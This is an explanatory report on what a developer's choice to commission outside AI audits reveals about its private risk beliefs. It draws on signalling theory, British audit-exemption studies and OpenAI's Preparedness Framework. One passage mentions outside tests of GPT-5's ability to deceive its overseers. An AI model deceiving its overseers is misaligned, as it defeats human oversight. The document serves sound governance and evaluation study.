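# Independence and information leakage in commissioned third-party AI audits

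## What the decision to hire an auditor can reveal

In an AI audit, outsiders examine an AI system or the company that builds it. They check whether the company's claims about safety and security are true and whether its practices meet a standard. Some laws now require audits. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) cites Illinois's SB 315, which requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. But much outside testing still happens because a developer asked for it.

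A developer that can choose whether to hire an auditor usually knows more about its model than anyone else does, because its staff have run tests, read logs and argued about the results. The undisclosed view of the model's danger that the developer forms from this work is its private risk belief. Information leakage here means inferences about that belief, rather than stolen secrets, that outsiders can draw from whether the developer commissions an audit, or from the audit's timing or scope.

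### Who takes part in an audit

The developer trains the model, holds the records and, where the law leaves it free, decides whether to have an audit. The auditor examines the model or the company. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, does this work for several leading developers, and accounting firms, law firms and security testers could do parts of it. The regulator may set the standard, require the audit or merely receive the report. The public, which includes business customers, investors and insurers as well as ordinary users, usually sees the least information. These roles can overlap. For example, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies that have tested models before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers then fixed safety problems the tests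 had found.

Developers also test their own models, often at length. Their staff pick the questions, run the tests and decide who reads the results. These staff know the system better than any outsider, but they work for a company that wants to release it. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a launch date. They define an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets applicable standards. They do not consider a company's internal audit department independent, even when it is separate from the product teams.

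Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, sort audits by who carries them out: the company itself (first party), a contractual counterparty such as a government buyer (second party), or an ostensibly independent body engaged for the purpose (third party). They add that a consultant hired by the company may appear to be a third party but still not count as external oversight, because the company pays. It is therefore unclear whether commissioned audits, meaning outside assessments that the developer asked for, count as external oversight. These audits range from a few days of testing through a software interface to weeks of work in the developer's offices.

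An audit's trigger is the condition that causes it to take place, such as a calendar date, an accident or a new release. A discretionary trigger depends on the developer's own judgement that an audit is warranted, whereas a default audit happens unless a stated exemption applies. Hiring an auditor leaks information about the developer's beliefs only when the trigger is discretionary, because a company that had no choice reveals nothing about its beliefs by complying.

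### What independence requires

An auditor is independent when it can choose its questions, reach its findings and report them without the audited company's influence. A company can gain influence over the auditor at several points, and safeguards at one point do little to protect the others.

A developer that chooses its own auditor can pick a lenient one or replace a strict one, a practice called auditor shopping. Brundage and colleagues note that letting companies choose has repeatedly caused problems in other industries, and they recommend standard terms of engagement to make shopping harder. When they wrote in January 2026, developers and evaluators still mostly negotiated each contract separately and in confidence, and outsiders sometimes could not even learn the evaluator's name.

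Payment is the more familiar worry. The fee must not depend on the result, but even then an auditor may expect the next contract, or the next round of access, to go to whoever was agreeable last time. Experiments have also shown that being hired by one side can change an expert's findings. Other fields limit dependence by treating a client that supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees as a threat to independence. Brundage and colleagues concede that such a limit is hard to apply to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) because there are so few clients. Insurers, regulators or an industry levy could fund audits instead, but Brundage and colleagues don't yet endorse any of these options because they see little evidence about how well each works.

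If the developer sets the scope of an audit by writing the list of tests, it can meet its commitments in form and leave the serious risks unexamined. The auditor therefore needs the freedom to set its own measures and follow up what it finds. What the auditor can see also depends on its access. Charnock and colleagues observe that most outside evaluations have tested models through external interfaces, so evaluators have to rely on the developer's word about monitoring, internal use and much else. They want evaluators to have the same access as an employee who does similar risk work.

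An auditor's honest findings help only the developer if the auditor cannot release them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies and gave all 12 a zero for committing to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. A developer may well allow a critical report without having promised to, but in 2025 evaluators had no such public commitment to cite if one of these developers objected.

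### The inference in numbers

Bayes' rule gives the size of the leak. It tells an observer how to revise an estimate on seeing new evidence, and all that matters is how much more often the evidence turns up in one case than in the other. For a model that its developer privately rates as either high-risk or low-risk, the rule reads:

P(high | audit) = P(audit | high) × P(high) ÷ [P(audit | high) × P(high) + P(audit | low) × P(low)]

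In a hypothetical group of 100 models, developers privately rate 20 as high-risk and 80 as low-risk. An observer who knows only these totals would put the chance that any given model was rated high-risk at 20%.

Suppose now that developers commission audits mostly when they are worried. They do so for 18 of the 20 high-risk models (90%) and 24 of the 80 low-risk ones (30%). An observer who learns that a model has an audit raises the estimated probability that it is high-risk from 20% to about 43%, because 18 of the 42 models with audits are high-risk. If the observer learns that a model has no audit, the estimate drops to about 3%, because only 2 of the 58 models without audits are high-risk.

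If developers instead seek audits mainly when they are confident, they might commission them for 20% of the high-risk models and 70% of the rest. Only 4 of the 60 audited models are then high-risk, so a commission lowers an observer's estimate that a model is high-risk from 20% to about 7%. Of the 40 models without an audit, 16 are high-risk, so the lack of an audit raises the estimate to 40%. Hiring an auditor can therefore raise or lower the observer's estimate, depending on why developers seek audits.

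| How models come to have an audit | High-risk among models with an audit | Estimate | High-risk among models without | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried developers commission (90% and 30%) | 18 of 42 | 43% | 2 of 58 | 3% |
| Confident developers commission (20% and 70%) | 4 of 60 | 7% | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| Observer gives each motive an even chance | 11 of 51 | 22% | 9 of 49 | 18% |
| Every model gets an audit | 20 of 100 | 20% | none | – |
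| A lottery picks half; worried developers choose for the rest | 19 of 71 | 27% | 1 of 29 | 3% |

If every model gets an audit, learning that an auditor was hired leaves the estimate at 20%, because audits are equally common in both groups. The audit's findings may still be informative.

The lottery only partly hides developers' decisions. It selects half of all models for audit at random, and the other half follow the worried pattern. Observers cannot tell a drawn model from a chosen one, so a commission raises the estimate only to about 27%. But an unaudited model must have missed the draw and then not been chosen, so its developer's decision stays fully visible and the estimate falls to 3%, as before.

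The row for an undecided observer matters most in practice. Someone who thinks worry and confidence are equally likely motives ends up with an estimate of 22% after an audit and 18% without one, so the decision hardly changes their view. Leakage therefore depends as much on what observers know about developers' habits as on the habits themselves. A decision that reveals little today could reveal much more once the company has a track record.

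All of these estimates concern the developer's belief, so the 43% is the chance that the company rates its model high-risk. Estimating the chance that the model is dangerous requires a separate judgement about how good the company's internal testing is, because developers can overestimate or underestimate the risk.

### Worried firms and confident firms

Both motives make commercial sense. A worried firm wants help because its staff have seen something they do not understand, or because they lack the expertise to rule a danger out, and finding a fault before release costs less than an incident after it. A confident firm expects a good result and wants a certificate to show to customers, insurers or a court. Brundage and colleagues list both kinds of benefit, noting that audits can catch problems before they become costly and can also win over hesitant enterprise customers and government agencies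 or set a product apart in a competitive tender.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes two earlier kinds of economic model in which a purchase reveals something about the buyer. In models of education as a signal, more talented workers buy more schooling, so the purchase is good news about them. In models of insurance, the people most likely to suffer a loss buy the most cover, so the purchase is bad news. Hiring an auditor can likewise be good or bad news about the client, and the contract may look the same in either case.

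The timing and scope of an audit can hint at why the developer commissioned it. A broad, open-ended request made while the developer could still change the model fits a search for faults. A narrow set of tests that the developer chose itself, run shortly before launch with a press release in mind, fits the purchase of a certificate. Neither clue is conclusive, since a tight schedule may only mean that the project ran late. A developer can also have both motives, for example if it is confident about chemical weapons but uneasy about hacking.

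For AI developers, this inference rests on signalling theory, the branch of economics that studies what people can learn about hidden facts from other people's choices, and not on measurement. Charnock and colleagues come closest to making it when they warn that reviews held at the developer's discretion may suffer from selection, for example if developers are readier to commission them when they expect favourable findings. They present this as a risk and do not count which models went to outside reviewers and which did not. Their example also doesn't rule out developers commissioning reviews because they are worried. The nearest measured effects come from audits of financial accounts, where British companies gained the right to stop being audited.

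### When silence counts as bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes an extreme case of the confident pattern. A seller has boxes that hold between zero and 100 apples, knows the number in each, may not lie, and can label them for free. A label reading "at least six" must mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have claimed seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, a blank label means an empty box. Because buyers assume the box holds the fewest apples consistent with the label, the seller does best by disclosing the exact number. Milgrom reached the same result for what he called persuasion games, in which an interested party, such as a salesman or regulated firm, chooses what evidence to show a decision-maker, such as a customer or regulator.

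Economists call this process unravelling. Suppose five developers have models that would score 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 for safety, and each knows its own score. If nobody commissions an audit, customers assume each model scores the average, 60. The developer at 100 therefore commissions an audit to prove its score is higher. The average of the four unaudited models is now 50, so the developer at 80 does the same. That lowers the average to 40, so the developer at 60 follows. In the end only the worst model has no audit, and customers infer from this that it is the worst.

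This claim is stronger than the Bayesian one. The observer in the numerical example had to know how often each kind of developer commissions audits, whereas Grossman's buyers need only know that a good seller could have proved its quality and had every reason to. If the argument held for AI, compulsory audits would be almost unnecessary, because observers would treat a developer's silence as proof that its system was poor.

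In practice, unravelling often fails. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) sets out eight assumptions behind the result and surveys what happens when they do not hold. For instance, restaurants have seldom posted their hygiene reports until the law required it. Several of the assumptions seem unlikely to hold for AI audits.

Cost is the simplest reason for a developer not to commission an audit. If an audit costs each of the five developers the equivalent of 15 points, those at 100, 80 and 60 still commission one. The developer at 40 would be left with only 25, so it does better to stay silent along with the developer at 20, because customers value silent developers at the pair's average of 30. Silence still counts against a developer, but it no longer identifies the worst one. Auditing a frontier developer also takes engineers' time and exposes trade secrets, so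 the silent group could be large and include some respectable models.

The argument also holds only if the seller knows its own quality and the audience knows that it does. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives an example in which tests are sometimes inconclusive, so a seller with bad results can stay silent and be mistaken for one with inconclusive results. AI evaluations produce many unclear results. A developer also may not know how dangerous its model is, and that is often the reason to hire an auditor.

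Outsiders may not even know whether an audit took place. Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, model a market in which buyers cannot tell a seller who never sought a certificate from one who got a poor result and hid it. They show that a for-profit certifier may prefer a precise, expensive certificate that only some sellers buy, although a coarser one could attract more sellers and leave the market better informed. They contrast American municipal bonds, of which only about half carry a credit rating, with dishwashers, where the much cruder Energy Star label covers 96% of the US market. A missing rating on a bond therefore doesn't stand out the way a missing label on a dishwasher does, and so far a missing audit on an AI model hasn't stood out either.

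Some customers never look for an audit, and others do not become more sceptical when they find none. Disclosure can also hurt a whole industry. Dranove and Jin cite cigarette makers, who all had reason to keep quiet about long-term harm even if some brands were less harmful than others. Likewise, the developer of the safest AI model might hesitate to publish an audit showing that the model is still worrying.

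### The leak to the auditor and the leak to everyone else

The auditor always learns that it has been hired. It also sees the date of the request, the questions on the list, and the questions the developer removed during negotiation. Regulators and the public see much less. For their own kind of assessment, Charnock and colleagues say that a developer and its evaluator might release nothing, a bare statement that a review occurred, a summary, or a detailed report. A confidentiality agreement can therefore almost completely prevent leakage to the public without limiting what the auditor learns.

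An auditor's knowledge that a developer is worried can harm the developer even if the auditor keeps it confidential. An auditor that senses urgency can hold out for a higher fee, or for wider access than the developer meant to give. Auditors also serve several developers. Brundage and colleagues count it as a benefit that auditors can carry good practice from one company to another, but a developer might fear that hints of its weak spots will reach those companies too, even if the contract forbids it. Charnock and colleagues warn that board minutes and incident reports may become subject to legally compelled disclosure once a company has shared them with an evaluator.

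This leak also affects independence. An auditor who reasons like the observer above starts from 43% under the worried pattern and has reason to investigate closely. Under the confident pattern, the same auditor starts from 7% and, if busy, might reasonably decide that a light check is enough. The developer's belief has then shaped the audit before anyone applied pressure. If the confident developer is wrong, the audit will be weakest when an outside view would have been most useful.

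The developer stands to lose more with the public, and that loss is harder to control. Customers may delay a purchase, a regulator may open an inquiry, and plaintiffs may later argue that the company knew. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) makes a similar legal point about risk reporting in general, noting that companies publish capability results because it helps sales, while reporting risks could raise their liability and invite lawsuits. Five companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon, named the outside parties they contracted with to evaluate risk, while Google, Meta, xAI and Alibaba did not.

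Patchy disclosure of that sort makes silence less informative. Suppose worried developers announce only half of their audits, chosen without regard to risk. An announced audit still implies a 43% chance that the model is high-risk. But the 79 models with no announced audit now include 11 high-risk ones, 9 of which were audited, so silence lowers the estimate only to 14% instead of 3%. Regulators who receive reports in confidence also know about the unannounced audits, which is one reason to treat their position as different from the public's, even though a developer may fear both.

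A developer that expects an audit request to reveal its concerns can protect itself by not commissioning the audit. Polinsky and Shavell (2006) study a similar problem in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. They find that firms learn more about the risks of their products when they may keep bad results private, because a duty to disclose makes it safer not to know. The difference disappears under strict liability, where a firm pays for harm whether or not it was careless. With commissioned audits, firms can be deterred earlier, since the request alone may reveal a concern before there is any result to hide.

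If half of the worried developers who would have commissioned an audit of a high-risk model now decide not to, auditors examine 9 high-risk models and 24 low-risk ones, and a commission raises the observer's estimate to 27%. The lottery lowered the estimate to the same figure, but it left only 1 of the 20 high-risk models without an outside examination, compared with 11 here.

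## British companies that were allowed to stop being audited

Between 1967 and 1994, every limited company in Britain had to be audited each year, which meant that an independent accountant checked its financial statements and gave an opinion on them. *The Demand for Audit in Private Firms* (Dedman, Kausar and Lennox, 2013) describes a common justification for this rule, which was that companies should provide audited accounts in return for limited liability, which protects their owners from the company's debts. Britain then let companies opt out, starting with the smallest, so researchers could compare what happened to companies that kept their auditors and those that did not.

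### How the audit became a choice

The Chancellor announced the first audit exemption in the November 1993 Budget. According to Hansard (1993), the record of parliamentary debates, the reason was that audits could cost the smallest companies far more than they were worth. From August 1994, *Companies Act 1985, Section 249A* (1994) exempted most companies with annual turnover of up to £90,000 from audit. Those with turnover between £90,000 and £350,000 could replace the audit with a less extensive accountant's report. The turnover limit for exemption from both the audit and the report rose to £350,000 in 1997, and *The Companies Act 1985 (Audit Exemption) (Amendment) Regulations 2000* (2000) raised it to £1 million.

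The largest change for research purposes came on 30 January 2004, when private companies were allowed to drop their audits if they met two of three conditions: sales of up to £5.6 million, assets of up to £2.8 million, and up to 50 employees. In an answer recorded in Hansard (2003), a minister put the number of newly exempt companies at 69,000, on top of 822,000 that already had the choice, and the saving at £94 million a year or more. Exempt companies still had to file accounts at Companies House, the public registry, so researchers could keep studying them after they dropped their audits.

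### Separating the choice from the check

An audit can improve a lender's opinion of a company in two ways. It provides assurance, because someone independent has checked the figures. If the audit is voluntary, the company's choice to have one is also a signal, because it could have avoided the check. These effects are usually hard to separate, since a company with a voluntary audit has both and a company without one has neither.

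The 2004 exemption made it possible to separate what a company signals by choosing an audit from the assurance the audit provides. A company that was audited in 2003 because the law required it, and in 2004 by choice, had the same assurance in both years. If nothing else changed, any difference in its credit rating must have come from the choice to be audited.

*Voluntary audits versus mandatory audits* (Lennox and Pittman, 2011) compares small private companies that kept their audits with those that dropped them. All 5,139 companies in the sample had audits in 2003. In 2004, 3,440 (67%) kept the audit and 1,699 (33%) dropped it at the first opportunity. Credit ratings rose for the companies that kept the audit and fell for those that dropped it. In ISCA's *Voluntary Versus Mandatory audits*, an article for accountants in Singapore, Lennox adds that the upgrades remained after the researchers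 controlled for changes in the economy and in each company's size and performance.

The downgrades are harder to interpret, because the companies that left both lost the assurance and sent a bad message. If lenders had judged the group correctly on average before 2004, the message alone could raise some companies' ratings and lower others', but not change the group's average. About two companies stayed for each one that left, so the message should have lowered each leaver's rating by about twice as much as it raised each stayer's. If, hypothetically, stayers gained 2 points on a rating scale, the message would explain a fall of 4 points among leavers. If leavers had actually fallen by 7 points, the other 3 would be due to losing the assurance.

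Dedman and Kausar, in separate work that Dedman and colleagues cite, also found a strong link between keeping the audit and having a higher credit score, even though companies that kept it reported lower profits on average. Companies that dropped the audit reported their finances less cautiously, which may explain both their higher profits and their lower scores. Losing the check itself therefore seems to have mattered, as well as the message sent by the choice. Average scores also rose in 2004 among larger private companies that still had to be audited, so part of the upgrade for companies that kept the audit voluntarily could reflect a general improvement that Lennox and Pittman's controls did not fully remove.

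Both studies measure a rating agency's opinion. An upgrade shows that the agency treated a company's choice to keep being audited as good news, but it does not show whether the companies that did so were more likely to repay.

A voluntary audit also seems to help a company borrow, invest and perform better. *Real effects of the audit choice* (Kausar, Shroff and White, 2016) used a natural experiment in which outside financiers could observe whether a firm had chosen an audit. Firms that chose one took on more debt, invested more and performed better, and their investment followed their opportunities more closely. The effects were stronger for firms that were short of finance and weaker for those with other ways to reassure lenders. That pattern fits the idea that financiers learned something new about a firm from its choice.

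### Who kept the audit

Dedman and colleagues followed 6,274 newly exempt companies from 2004 to 2006 to find out which ones kept the audit. Companies were more likely to keep it if they were riskier, were about to raise new share capital, or had a structure that made it harder for owners and lenders to monitor managers.

This last result seems to conflict with the upgrades, since a choice that riskier companies make more often should count against them. The likely explanation is that lenders and rating agencies had already marked companies down for the profits, debts and unpaid invoices shown in their public accounts. But they could not see whether a company's directors were willing to let an outsider check those figures until it chose to be audited.

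Companies were not always free to drop the audit, however. Dedman and colleagues describe a survey of 204 finance chiefs in Canada, which relaxed a similar rule in 1994. In the first year 73% of the companies kept their audits, and the most important reason was that their lenders required it. An outsider can learn little about a borrower's character from an audit that a loan agreement demands. In Britain, a representative of the British Bankers' Association said in Accountancy Age's *Audit threshold rise costs firms £360m* that banks would still ask for audited accounts when a company wanted to borrow a significant extra sum, but had other information for day-to-day purposes.

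Keeping an audit in 2004 was also a less clear signal because a company that made no decision kept its auditor by default. Dedman and colleagues found a strong drift away from audits over the next two years, which suggests that some companies that kept their auditors at first had not got round to dropping them. A company that still had an audit in 2006 was more likely to have wanted one than a company that had one in 2004.

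Even when audits were compulsory, a company's audit fee could reveal its attitude to being audited. In 2003, the last year of the requirement, companies that later stopped being audited paid £4,270 on average, against £5,680 for those that continued. The gap remained after Lennox and Pittman allowed for company size and the choice of audit firm. Lennox concludes that the companies that stopped had been buying as little auditing as they could. Requiring every company to have an audit hides which ones wanted it, but reluctant companies can still pay for less work, and anyone who compares the fees may notice.

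Before 2004, a company dissatisfied with its auditor could only switch to another firm. Once exempt, it could stop being audited. Companies that had bought other services from their auditor, such as tax advice, were more likely to keep the audit, so many of the auditors who kept their clients risked losing this extra income too if they upset them. Auditors of small companies also faced lighter ethical rules on selling these services. Dedman and colleagues report no strong evidence that selling other services makes audits worse, though investors trust the auditor less when it happens.

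### How hiring can sort borrowers

A company in trouble could also hire an auditor to look respectable, so something else must make hiring one a credible signal. Melumad and Thoman (1990), in *On Auditors and the Courts in an Adverse Selection Setting*, analyse a market in which the lender cannot observe how likely a borrower is to go bankrupt. The auditor decides how hard to work and what to report, and either the lender or the borrower can sue if it doubts the report.

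A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows how the decision to hire an auditor can sort borrowers by type. Half of all borrowers are safe and half are risky. To cover its expected losses, a lender charges a safe borrower £5,000 and a risky one £20,000, or £12,500 each if it cannot tell them apart. An audit costs £4,000, always clears safe borrowers and exposes 90% of risky ones.

Suppose that only safe borrowers hire auditors, so the lender charges anyone without an audit £20,000. A safe borrower who hires an auditor pays only £9,000, with £4,000 going to the auditor and £5,000 to the lender, so the audit is worth buying. A risky borrower who hired one would save £15,000 on the lender's charge if the auditor missed the problem, but the chance of that is only 10%. The expected saving of £1,500 is less than the auditor's fee, so risky borrowers don't hire auditors. The lender can therefore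 tell which borrowers are safe from who has hired an auditor, before it reads any report.

If the auditor caught only half of the risky borrowers, their expected saving would be £7,500 and they would hire auditors too. With these numbers, hiring an auditor stops separating safe borrowers from risky ones once the auditor catches fewer than about 73% of the risky ones. Hiring an auditor is therefore convincing only if the audit could plausibly go badly. A lenient auditor hurts honest clients too, because hiring one no longer distinguishes them from risky borrowers. Auditor shopping has the same effect, since risky borrowers would find the firm most likely to pass them.

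In Melumad and Thoman's model, the threat of a lawsuit helps keep the auditor honest. Higher damages give the lender better information and bring borrowing costs closer to what they would be if lenders knew each borrower's risk. Courts may therefore have a reason to make auditors pay more than the lender or borrower lost.

### What compulsion costs

Auditing everyone stops the leak, as in the earlier Bayesian example, but Lennox and Pittman argue that it also suppresses useful information. In Lennox's illustration, a lender may reasonably trust a company that volunteers for an audit more than one that doesn't. If the law requires both to be audited, the lender can no longer use that choice to identify the more trustworthy company.

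In the example above, if audits are compulsory and catch 90% of risky borrowers, 50 safe borrowers and 5 risky ones out of every 100 receive a clean report. The lender spreads the expected losses on those 5 across all 55, so it charges each of them about £6,400. That is roughly £1,400 more than the £5,000 safe borrowers paid when risky borrowers stayed away from audits. If the auditor catches only half of the risky borrowers, both types hire one voluntarily. The choice to be audited then reveals nothing about a borrower, so making audits compulsory loses no information.

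Compulsory audits can also slow employment growth. In *Free to choose*, Huq, Daunfeldt and colleagues (2018) studied a similar reform in Sweden and estimated that firms that were allowed to skip audits increased their employment growth rate by 0.39%, or 1,830 jobs in the following year.

The main argument for making audits compulsory is that they are a public good. Suppliers, lenders and prospective investors can all use audited accounts without paying for them, so a company that weighs only its own costs and benefits will buy too little auditing. Lennox accepts this reasoning but thinks it fails when few outsiders benefit, as may be true of a small family firm. In that case the shareholders can decide for themselves.

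Companies can also misjudge their own interests. Since April 2025 the exemption has covered most companies with a turnover of up to £15 million, and the British government is considering whether to extend it to medium-sized companies with a turnover of up to £54 million. Its consultation paper, *Modernising Corporate Reporting to support long-term economic growth* (2026), warns that a company may drop its audit and learn only later, when it applies for a loan, that the lender wants three years of audited accounts. Such a company has nothing to hide, so a lender would be wrong to take the missing audit as a sign of bad character.

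### How far the analogy with AI holds

British lenders had good reasons to treat a company's voluntary audit as a good sign, but many of those reasons depend on features that AI audits lack. Two of these differences could make voluntarily commissioning an AI audit a bad sign.

One difference between these companies and AI developers is how much outsiders already know. A lender could judge most of a company's risk from its filed accounts, so the choice to be audited mainly revealed how open the directors were. AI developers publish no comparable figures on how dangerous their models are. When a developer hires an auditor, outsiders may learn about both its openness and its worries, and they have little other evidence to tell the two apart.

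The other is what the client gets from the audit. Checking the accounts does not make an insolvent company solvent, so a company that expects a bad result has little to gain. A worried AI developer, by contrast, can use the findings to repair its model and may be able to keep them private. The borrowing example would be similar if risky borrowers could hide a bad report and use the auditor's advice to become safer. Those borrowers would then be the most eager to hire an auditor, and a lender who learned that a borrower had hired one would be right to raise the interest rate.

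The difference in timing supports the same conclusion. The British companies that kept their audits were continuing an annual routine, so nobody would take a renewed contract as a sign of alarm. A developer that requests a one-off audit soon after an internal test or an incident may lead people to ask what changed.

Other differences would weaken the message without reversing it. Accounting standards set much of what an auditor must examine, and a company cannot limit the audit to its most flattering figures. An AI developer that chooses its own tests can make a bad result unlikely, which has the same effect as an auditor who catches too few risky borrowers. Rating agencies could also compare thousands of companies and see which ones later defaulted, but there are only a few leading AI developers, and serious incidents are too rare to show whether those that hired auditors were safer.

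These differences also weaken the case against compulsory AI audits. Outsiders who cannot tell worried developers from confident ones learn little from a developer's choice to be audited, so removing that choice would lose little information for now. The public-good argument for compulsion is also stronger than it was for small companies, because an unsafe model could harm many people who have no contract with its developer and no say in whether it hires an auditor.

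The British results apply most directly to a developer that has regular, broad audits and publishes the findings. If such a developer stopped the audits, outsiders would have much the same reason for suspicion as lenders had in 2004. The results apply much less to a one-time, confidential review that a developer requests on a question it chooses.

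## OpenAI's framework: outside testing when the company thinks it is needed

The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the published policy of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, on AI capabilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It sets out the conditions under which OpenAI would ask outsiders to test a model more deeply. A tester or regulator who knows these conditions can try to infer from a request for testing what OpenAI's own tests found.

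The framework tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has a High and a Critical threshold. In biology, for example, a model reaches High if it gives someone with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat, and Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a High model and while it develops a Critical one.

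This second version of the framework dates from April 2025. In May 2026 the company added its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with new laws in California and the European Union, but OpenAI (2026) still called the older document the foundation of its approach. In August the company announced a revision. The High and Critical ratings were still in use in November, when OpenAI released a model for finding security flaws, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

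### From automated tests to outside testers

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the framework covers. It tests a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests, with the best supporting software available, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of the model. OpenAI also sets indicative thresholds, scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached High or Critical. The tests measure only stand-ins for the real danger, such as advice on laboratory problems, so a high score does not prove that the model has reached either level.

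Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI leaders who advise on safeguards and releases. The group can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend safeguards. If the scores stayed below the indicative thresholds, it can conclude that the model has not crossed one and recommend nothing further. If it needs more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", which might involve experts trying to get dangerous help from the model, laboratory studies, or an assessment by outside evaluators. OpenAI can also do a deep dive without outsiders.

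OpenAI provides for outside tests of what a model can do when it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, for example because of results its advisory group has seen, and when outside testing is available and feasible. Under a separate provision, OpenAI also decides whether a release warrants having outsiders try to break the model's safeguards, and it may seek such tests particularly for models above the High threshold. The advisory group may also ask independent experts for their opinion of the evidence.

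All of these triggers are at OpenAI's discretion. But for High models, OpenAI requires outside auditors to check its computer security controls regularly, so a scheduled audit does not indicate a new concern.

The whole company may not share the belief behind a request for outside testing. OpenAI's leadership appoints the advisory group's members, makes the final decisions and can act without the group. Some of those involved might want testing because they are worried, while others might agree to it because they expect it to end the argument. A tester can't tell from the request alone which view prevailed.

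### What a request could reveal

Under the framework, OpenAI can go straight to safeguards for a model that has clearly crossed a threshold, and it doesn't need to test a model further if it is clearly below. If OpenAI asks outside testers to examine a model's capabilities in more depth, that suggests it is unsure about them. If it asks them to attack the safeguards, that suggests it already expects to need those safeguards, which is usually a more worrying sign about the model. Neither inference is certain, because OpenAI also plans periodic deep dives to check that its automated tests still work.

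The scope of a request for outside testing can reveal much more than the fact that the developer made one. Suppose a developer has 100 major releases, and its own tests point to dangerous hacking ability in 10 of them. It sends all 100 models to outsiders for a standard set of checks that includes hacking. An observer who hears that outsiders are testing one of these models still sees a 10% chance that the developer is worried about its hacking ability.

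Now suppose the developer also orders a second round of tests, limited to hacking, for 8 of the 10 worrying models. It orders the same round for 9 of the other 90, perhaps because a tester has a new method to try. Of the 17 models that get the second round, 8 worry the developer, so news of that round raises the estimate to 47%. If there is no second round, the estimate falls to about 2%, because only 2 of the remaining 83 models are worrying.

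The subject of the request can also reveal information. If OpenAI asked only for hacking tests, anyone who heard about the request would know which of the three areas was causing concern, and a rival or an attacker could infer where the new model was likely to be strong. Someone who heard only that OpenAI wanted extra tests would not know the area.

But many testers are specialists, so the requests they receive are always narrow. METR measures how long a task a model can complete on its own, while SecureBio tests knowledge of virology. A virology tester who is asked only about virology learns little from the request, because other organisations may be testing everything else. To learn more, the tester would need to know what OpenAI asked the others to test, or whether its own request had changed since the previous release.

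OpenAI usually applies the framework to models that are ready for release, but it will assess an unfinished version if it forecasts that the model could pose a severe risk during development. A request for outside testing long before any planned launch could be a sign of such a forecast, or it could be ordinary preparation, since outsiders have tested early versions of OpenAI's models for years.

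The public usually learns about the tests later. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results in each tracked area and the reasons for its decision. If a model is above High, it also promises to describe the safeguards. Once the rating is public, nobody needs to infer it from the company's choice of testers. Leakage therefore matters most before a launch, or when OpenAI uses a model internally and publishes nothing about it.

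### Why a routine request is weak evidence

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside testing as a regular practice that began with GPT-4. Before GPT-5's release, outside organisations examined the model's ability to work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI says these tests supplement those its framework requires. A tester who receives the usual request before a major launch therefore learns mainly that a launch is coming.

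This is OpenAI's own account, and it doesn't list releases that had no outside testing. The framework also doesn't require the company to continue the practice, although stopping would look suspicious, as it did for the British companies.

OpenAI can also have practical reasons for not requesting outside tests. When it prepared gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it wanted to know whether an attacker could retrain the model to reach High capability in biology or hacking. Few organisations outside the major AI developers had the computers and expertise to run that experiment, so OpenAI ran it internally and asked outsiders to review its methods and results over several weeks. It changed the experiment in response to their comments. An observer who didn't know about this shortage could have misread the lack of independent tests as a sign that OpenAI was confident or had something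 to hide.

The High threshold has also become less informative as models have improved. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High for hacking, and it later gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same rating. Once new models routinely count as High, a request to test their safeguards is no longer a sign that anything unusual has happened.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* gives a different example, outside stress tests of safeguards for models "approaching or reaching a new risk tier". A request made for that reason would reveal more, because it would mean the new model might be more dangerous than its predecessors. But OpenAI says only that it may seek such tests. OpenAI also treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it cannot rule this out, so even a new rating can reflect caution more than direct evidence of danger.

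Government testing was not limited to one of OpenAI's ratings either. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team evaluated both GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, and GPT-6 Astra, which it had rated Critical. The team may have included Sol only for comparison. It is unclear from the abstract who requested the tests, so they may not have been commissioned audits. OpenAI probably cooperated, though, since the testers used versions with the cyber safeguards switched off.

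### When OpenAI announced its own doubts

OpenAI's internal tests of Astra, then an unreleased model, showed large advances in programming and hacking over a few days. On the night of 6 August 2026, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability. The next day it published this conclusion in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), where it also said that government agencies and selected AI safety organisations would test the model.

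After that, nobody had to infer OpenAI's belief from the request. The company announced the tests just after an alarming internal result, which fits the pattern of a company requesting tests because it is worried. But it had arranged outside tests for GPT-5 too, so it might well have done the same for Astra without any alarm. The concern may have changed only the timing, scope or urgency of the request.

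It also changed the conditions for testers, because OpenAI said it would recommend security controls to outside partners for higher-risk tests. Such precautions make it difficult to hide the reason for an audit. Even if the company had kept its conclusion private, a tester who received unusually strict instructions could have guessed that this model was different.

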